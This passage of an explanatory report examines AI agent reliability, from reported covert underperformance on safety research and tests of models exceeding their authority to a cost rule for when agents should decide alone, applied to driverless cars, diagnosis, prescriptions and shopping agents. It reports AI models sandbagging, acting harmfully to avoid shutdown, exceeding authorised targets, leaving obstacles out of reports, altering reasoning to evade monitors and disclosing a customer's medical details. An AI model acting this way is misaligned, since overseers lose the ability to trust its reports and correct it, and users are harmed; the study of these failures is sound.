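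Safety researchers often make models misbehave on purpose, for instance to test whether a monitor would notice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks this work is similar to what models learn to refuse, but not similar enough for them to refuse it outright. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

The training scores may have contributed. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that in some tests, one grader gave higher scores to quiet withholding than to either an open refusal or a full attempt. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause.

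### When to refuse openly

OpenAI accepts that a model may decline a task for safety reasons, as long as it tells the user what it won't do. The user can then explain the task, give it to somebody else or drop it. If the model does less than it was asked to without saying so, the user may conclude that the idea behind the task doesn't work, and make an unsound decision.

An agent with a minor worry can do the work and mention it, and if it is unsure what the owner wants, it can ask. Refusing makes sense when the agent would still expect serious harm after hearing the answer. Suppose the shop tells its agent to stop warning customers about scorched sockets because the warnings lead to bad reviews. If the agent pretended to agree and kept sending warnings, customers would be safer for the moment, but the shop could no longer trust its reports. The agent would do better to tell the shop that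 it won't close such cases without a warning, and leave them for a person to handle.

However, someone has to read the refusal. If no person approves an agent's actions and nobody reads its log, a refusal has much the same effect as silence. Developers also have to score refusals sensibly in training, because if a refusal earns nothing and a low-effort attempt earns partial credit, the agent will learn to make low-effort attempts.

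### Where instructions run out

There is also good evidence that models are getting better at staying within their instructions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when a task was very hard or impossible. Claude's "desperate" pattern made cheating more likely in the same kind of situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra also triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

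The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking. In its simulated security tests, Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions prohibited anything not listed. A model that looks obedient in one test can evidently look reckless in another, and owners can reduce the risk by stating the limits explicitly.

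No owner can spell out every limit, so in October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave, to put more weight on judgement. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes faithfulness as the foundation. Being faithful means understanding what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally, while remaining under human oversight.

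Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it. It should also check with people who might not stand by a request on reflection. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, likes this advice but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases.

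By this standard, the agent with the kettle complaint should pay the refund and warn the customer about the socket, even though nobody told it to. It should ask before recalling every kettle rather than assume the shop would want that, because a recall is expensive and hard to undo.

Models can also misuse the freedom to interpret rules. In a study by Chloe Li and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models trained on rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harmful acts. For example, a model might treat its own deletion as an irreversible step that a rule was meant to prevent. The researchers also trained models on documents explaining the reasons for their values before teaching them how to behave. In scenarios where an agent faced shutdown, this cut harmful actions from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to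 5% in another. They have not tested whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning, the stage at which o3 became more reward-seeking. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully live up to the new Model Spec.

### Outside the tests

Nobody knows how common these failures are in ordinary use. The best figures come from the daily work of OpenAI staff, where Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of requests about safety and 0.11% of requests about capabilities.

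Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI treats the 0.25% as a possible lower bound. In the paired coding tasks, removing attempts with such explicit decisions closed only 0.3 points of the gap, while removing those with any ethical doubt closed almost four more points. Doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning on safety requests, about 30 times as often as explicit decisions, but they don't always lead to worse work. AI researchers' requests also differ from those of a shop or hospital, where the rate could be much lower or higher.

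Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less reliable way to find out what purpose it is pursuing. When researchers instructed Astra to alter its written reasoning, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the evidence doesn't show that Astra often hides its reasoning from ordinary users.

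Tests could make a model look worse or better than it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed practice tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but refused harmful requests from ordinary users just as the normal version did, so graded tests would make it look worse than it usually was. The late version of o3 would look better than it was in any test that it judged to reward honesty. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor did, which makes its results harder to interpret.

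Real use has already exposed failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after staff saw it fail in new ways. OpenAI built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) reports that in the autumn the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

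GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Users will seldom notice this because they have no fuller report to compare with. Running the agent again may not help, since a wrong aim, unlike a random mistake, can produce the same result every time. A shop could instead use OpenAI's method and give its agent pairs of complaints that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the customer mentions leaving a review. If the agent is more generous to customers who mention one, it is probably trying to get good ratings.

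## How reliable must a system be before it decides alone?

A shop will never have a perfect agent, and the clerk it pays in the meantime also makes mistakes. The useful comparison is between letting the agent decide a case and having a person decide it. Which is better depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and how careful and expensive the person is.

### A rule for acting or asking

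Say that a right decision gains b, a wrong one loses c, and the agent is wrong with probability e. If the agent acts alone, the average result is

(1 − e)b − ec = b − e(b + c)

Asking a person costs k, which includes any delay, and the person is wrong with probability h. The average result of asking is

b − h(b + c) − k

Acting alone is better when

e < h + k / (b + c)

The sum b + c is the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one. If a right decision gains $5, a wrong one loses $95, asking a person costs $2 and the person never errs, the limit on the agent's error rate is 2/100, so it has to be right at least 98% of the time to decide alone. If a wrong decision loses $9,995 instead, the limit is 2/10,000 and the agent has to be right at least 99.98% of the time.

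Reliability researchers at Princeton University say that a system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably is unacceptable for automated work such as customer service. If asking costs $2, they are right by this rule whenever more than $20 is at stake, because a 10% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of $2. When less is at stake, 90% is reliable enough for the system to decide alone.

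An agent can also do nothing, which gains and loses nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing only if e is below b/(b + c), which is 5% in the $95 example. So if nobody is available to ask, the limit rises from 2% to 5%.

In the rule, e is the chance of being wrong in the case at hand, not the agent's average error rate. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time overall could still decide many cases alone if it could identify the safe ones. Agents' stated confidence is still a poor guide to which cases are safe, so owners mostly have to sort cases by type and rely on the agent's record with each type.

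It takes a long record to show that a system rarely makes mistakes. If its error rate is e, the chance of n flawless decisions in a row falls to 5% when n is about 3/e. About 150 flawless decisions are therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 2%, but it takes about 15,000 to show that it is below 0.02%. Even the business test that ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks produced only about 10,000 attempts per model, and repeating a task gives little evidence about performance on new ones.

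### When the person also makes mistakes

If the person is wrong 3% of the time, the two limits on the agent's error rate become 5% and 3.02%. At high stakes the burden of asking hardly matters, and the agent mainly has to be better than the person. Requiring 99.98% reliability makes sense only if the person is about that reliable.

People who approve an agent's proposals are not deciding afresh, however, so their error rate depends on the agent's. If a reviewer catches a share r of the agent's mistakes and never rejects a good proposal, the agent should act alone when

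e < k / (r(b + c))

With $100 at stake and a $2 review, the limit on the agent's error rate is 2% for a reviewer who catches every error, 4% for one who catches half, and 20% for one who catches a tenth. The 20% limit means only that the review isn't worth paying for, not that the agent is safe. At that error rate, the agent would lose an average of $15 per decision, so the owner should turn it off.

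Partially automated cars show why reviewers miss things. The driver must stay alert and ready to take over, but the monotony of supervising wears down attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### Mistakes that can be undone, and mistakes that spread

An owner can lower the reliability an agent needs by making its mistakes reversible. If the owner notices 90% of the $9,995 mistakes in time to undo them for $5 each, the average loss per mistake falls to about $1,004, and the agent needs to be right 99.8% of the time instead of 99.98%. The owner could achieve this in an afternoon by adding a waiting period before payment. If METR's trend holds, cutting the agent's own errors tenfold would take roughly one and a half to three years.

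Rare disasters, by contrast, lower the limit. If one in 1,000 of the $95 mistakes instead cost $1 million, the average loss would rise to about $1,095 and the limit would fall from 2% to 0.18%. An agent at that limit would cause a disaster about once in 550,000 decisions, so a trial of a few thousand would almost certainly miss the danger. Because the rule uses average losses, an owner whom a single disaster would bankrupt should set an even lower limit.

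Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time. If 1,000 branches of a bank each have a clerk who gets about 2% of payments wrong, around 20 in every 1,000 payments go wrong. If the branches instead run copies of one agent with a shared fault, all 1,000 payments might go wrong on one day in 50, and none on the other days. The average is the same, and so is the required accuracy if the total loss is just the sum of the individual losses. But a bank that can easily cover 20 bad payments may have to shut its payment system after 1,000. If the shutdown costs another $400,000, each mistake costs $400 more, and the agent has to be right 99.6% of the time.

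Shared faults also make a good record less informative, because 1,000 copies that handle the same situation correctly provide little more evidence than one. But engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 clerks.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has the best record of any AI system that makes dangerous decisions alone. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

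| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Any injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

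These are Waymo's own figures, but outside checks point the same way. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers the first 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, its main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

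The insurers' institute did its own analysis in July 2026 of about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. It excluded duplicate reports and crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars still had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars had 4% more than human drivers, though the sample was small.

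When a cyclist swerves, there is no time for a self-driving car to consult a person, so the choice is whether a person or the machine should drive. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Even if a human driver cost nothing, the rule would favour the machine on the streets where Waymo operates.

It helps a great deal that driving is a narrow job. A car can steer, brake or accelerate, and its purpose is the same on every trip. Its failures also become known quickly because companies must report crashes to the federal government. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer. Waymo's cars have now driven 19 times that distance. By contrast, an agent that decides what a shop should sell makes a few big choices a month, and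 nobody has a national average to compare them with.

Even so, Waymo's project began in 2009 and the public could not ride without a driver until 2020. The figures don't cover motorways, and they count deaths together with serious injuries, so they can't show how much deaths alone have fallen. They also describe past software, and a faulty update could reach many cars before anyone noticed. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so outsiders can't calculate its competitors' crash rates.

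### Diagnosing patients

In medicine, AI's largest lead over people was measured in a simulation. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, software that organises several AI agents into something like a panel of doctors. The software starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. The study compared it with generalist physicians who worked alone.

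| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

These figures come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Without reference materials, the physicians got 22% of the hard cases right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

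Most of the system's accuracy came from the language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5, with only a short prompt, reached 78.9% accuracy on the hard cases at an estimated $8,400 in tests per patient. Adding the panel raised that accuracy by about four points and saved about $3,000, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Base models may also be near the limit of their accuracy on the hard cases, since *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced the system, reported 78.6% for the older model o3.

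In the rule, the system's error rate would be 17%, far below the lone generalist's 64%. But a hospital would normally send such a puzzling patient to specialists, and Microsoft didn't test any. If a specialist team were wrong 10% of the time, the system would be the worse choice whenever the stakes were high.

The emergency cases all come from patients whom the hospital admitted, so they can't show how often the system would order needless tests or treatment for someone who should go home. Researchers also didn't measure whether anyone got better in either set of cases. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their ordinary care, but it hasn't given a start date.

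### Renewing prescriptions

Utah is testing a much narrower medical decision with real patients. Since the winter of 2025–26, software from the company Doctronic has reviewed requests to renew doctors' prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the software can't start a treatment or change a dose, and the programme excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Under the original plan, doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the software renewed prescriptions in that class on its own.

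It has not got that far. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The first five months' results suggest why that is sensible. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It held back in the other 28%, and the doctors thought the caution justified in 69% of them. Out of 100 requests, that gives:

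| The software's choice | The doctor agreed | The doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Hold back | 19 | 9 |

The six renewals that doctors would not have approved are the worrying ones. If a doctor's check costs $10 and never fails, a 9% error rate is acceptable only when less than about $111 is at stake, and a harmful renewal of a diabetes drug could easily cost more. With $1,000 at stake, the software would have to be right 99% of the time. But waiting for a doctor can also do harm. If a patient went without blood pressure tablets while waiting, and this raised the total cost of the check to $100, the acceptable error rate with $1,000 at stake would rise from 1% to 10%, and the software would meet it.

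A disagreement also isn't always an error, since a cautious doctor might want a recent blood test. The doctors in the trial work with Doctronic, though, so they have some reason to be generous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes the small sample and reports that the state has begun an independent review. Before the trial, the company said its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That was a different task, but the drop to 91% is a good reason to test a system on the exact decision it will make.

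Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it and that the programme put patients at risk. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs from it, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. Federal regulators have signalled that they don't plan to step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

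In October the state approved three more trials. One lets an app from Nolla Health choose among eight acne creams and gels and write a patient's first prescription. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) sets out the conditions. Doctors check prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check a monthly sample of at least 10%. To move to each new stage, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time, a threshold Doctronic's 91% would not have met, and must never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient can't have the drug.

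This fits the rule's logic fairly well. Checking afterwards helps only if mistakes are reversible, and a patient whose skin turns red can stop using a cream. The hard-stop condition is weaker than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients had a reason not to get the drug, an app that missed a quarter of such reasons on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

### Agents that shop and write email

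Personal agents make smaller but far more varied decisions. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, run all the time on their own computers and work through whatever apps the user connects. Meta's competing agent, Muse, has more than 10 million users. OpenAI says in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that users can write their own rules for what a dot may do, and that a separate check runs before it acts.

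The companies are strictest about money, and do not yet let their agents decide on a purchase alone. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November, a dot can find a product and fill in the order, but the user has to approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Muse works in much the same way, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Refunds can need approval too. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television has dropped in price by $300, but requests the refund only once the user agrees.

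Asking for a fingerprint makes sense because it takes the user so little effort. If that effort is worth 20 cents and $100 is at stake, the agent would have to be right 99.8% of the time before skipping the request was worthwhile. This assumes the user reads the request. If the user approves out of habit and catches only one mistake in ten, the request is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 2% of the time.

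OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. A limit reduces the possible loss, so the agent can be less accurate and still break even. If a bad purchase loses at most $20 and a good one gains $5, the required accuracy falls to 80%. Some sellers refuse agents altogether. Delta and United ban their purchases, and Amazon blocked Muse, citing privacy and security.

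There seems to be no public count of these agents' mistakes comparable to the crash reports for driverless cars. The known failures come mostly from experiments, such as the one with the £350 train ticket. A spending limit would not have stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from passing on the customer's medical details. Nobody can take such details back once five organisations have them, so an agent's emails to strangers may need approval more than its small purchases do.

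### Whose loss counts

An owner can also get the wrong answer by leaving other people's losses out of c. A shop saves $2 each time its agent decides without the clerk, but if the agent ignores a scorched socket, the customer's house could burn down. The rule gives a sound answer only if c includes the customer's loss.

Legal responsibility is one way to make owners count such losses. Utah's October agreements suspend some state licensing rules but don't protect the companies from lawsuits, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its software. Nolla's prescriptions still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. If one harms somebody, it may be hard to say whether the clinician, the company or the state, which waived the usual rule, should be held responsible.

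The table below applies the rule to different decisions. The percentages are based on assumed costs and, unless the table says otherwise, on the assumption that the person never makes mistakes. "Self-knowledge" means knowing which cases to hand over to a person, and "purpose" means pursuing what the owner actually wants.

| Decision | Error rate needed | Best evidence now | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
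| Driving a taxi on city streets | Below people's 3.77 injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 for Waymo, to June 2026 | Accountability: other companies don't publish mileage |
| Changing software, where tests catch nine in ten $95 mistakes and asking costs $2 | 14% | Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on changes that a maintainer would accept (November 2026) | Accuracy |
| Handling a customer's request, with $100 at stake and $2 to ask | 2% | Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of attempts, but GPT-6 Astra did nearly half the tasks dependably | Accuracy on some tasks, consistency on others |
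| Making a payment, with $10,000 at stake and $2 to ask | 0.02% | Showing this would take about 15,000 varied, flawless decisions | Consistency |
| Diagnosing a very hard case | Below that of a specialist team, which Microsoft did not test | 17% for MAI-DxO in simulation; 64% for lone generalists | Accuracy with real patients, and self-knowledge |
| Renewing a prescription, with $1,000 at stake and $10 to ask | 1% | Doctors rejected 9% of recommended renewals | Accuracy |
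| Prescribing an acne cream, with $200 at stake and $10 to ask | 5%, which is also Utah's standard | Trial began in October 2026 | Accountability |
| Buying something for a user, with $100 at stake and a 20-cent scan | 0.2% | Wrong charges and refunds are the most common breach in Princeton's tests | Consistency |
| Emailing strangers about a user's affairs | Very low, because nobody can take back a disclosure | One of six agents in the train ticket experiment disclosed the customer's illnesses | Purpose, and self-knowledge |
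| Running a small business | No worse than a human owner's, though few decisions can be scored singly | All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial lost money | Accuracy, especially in setting priorities |
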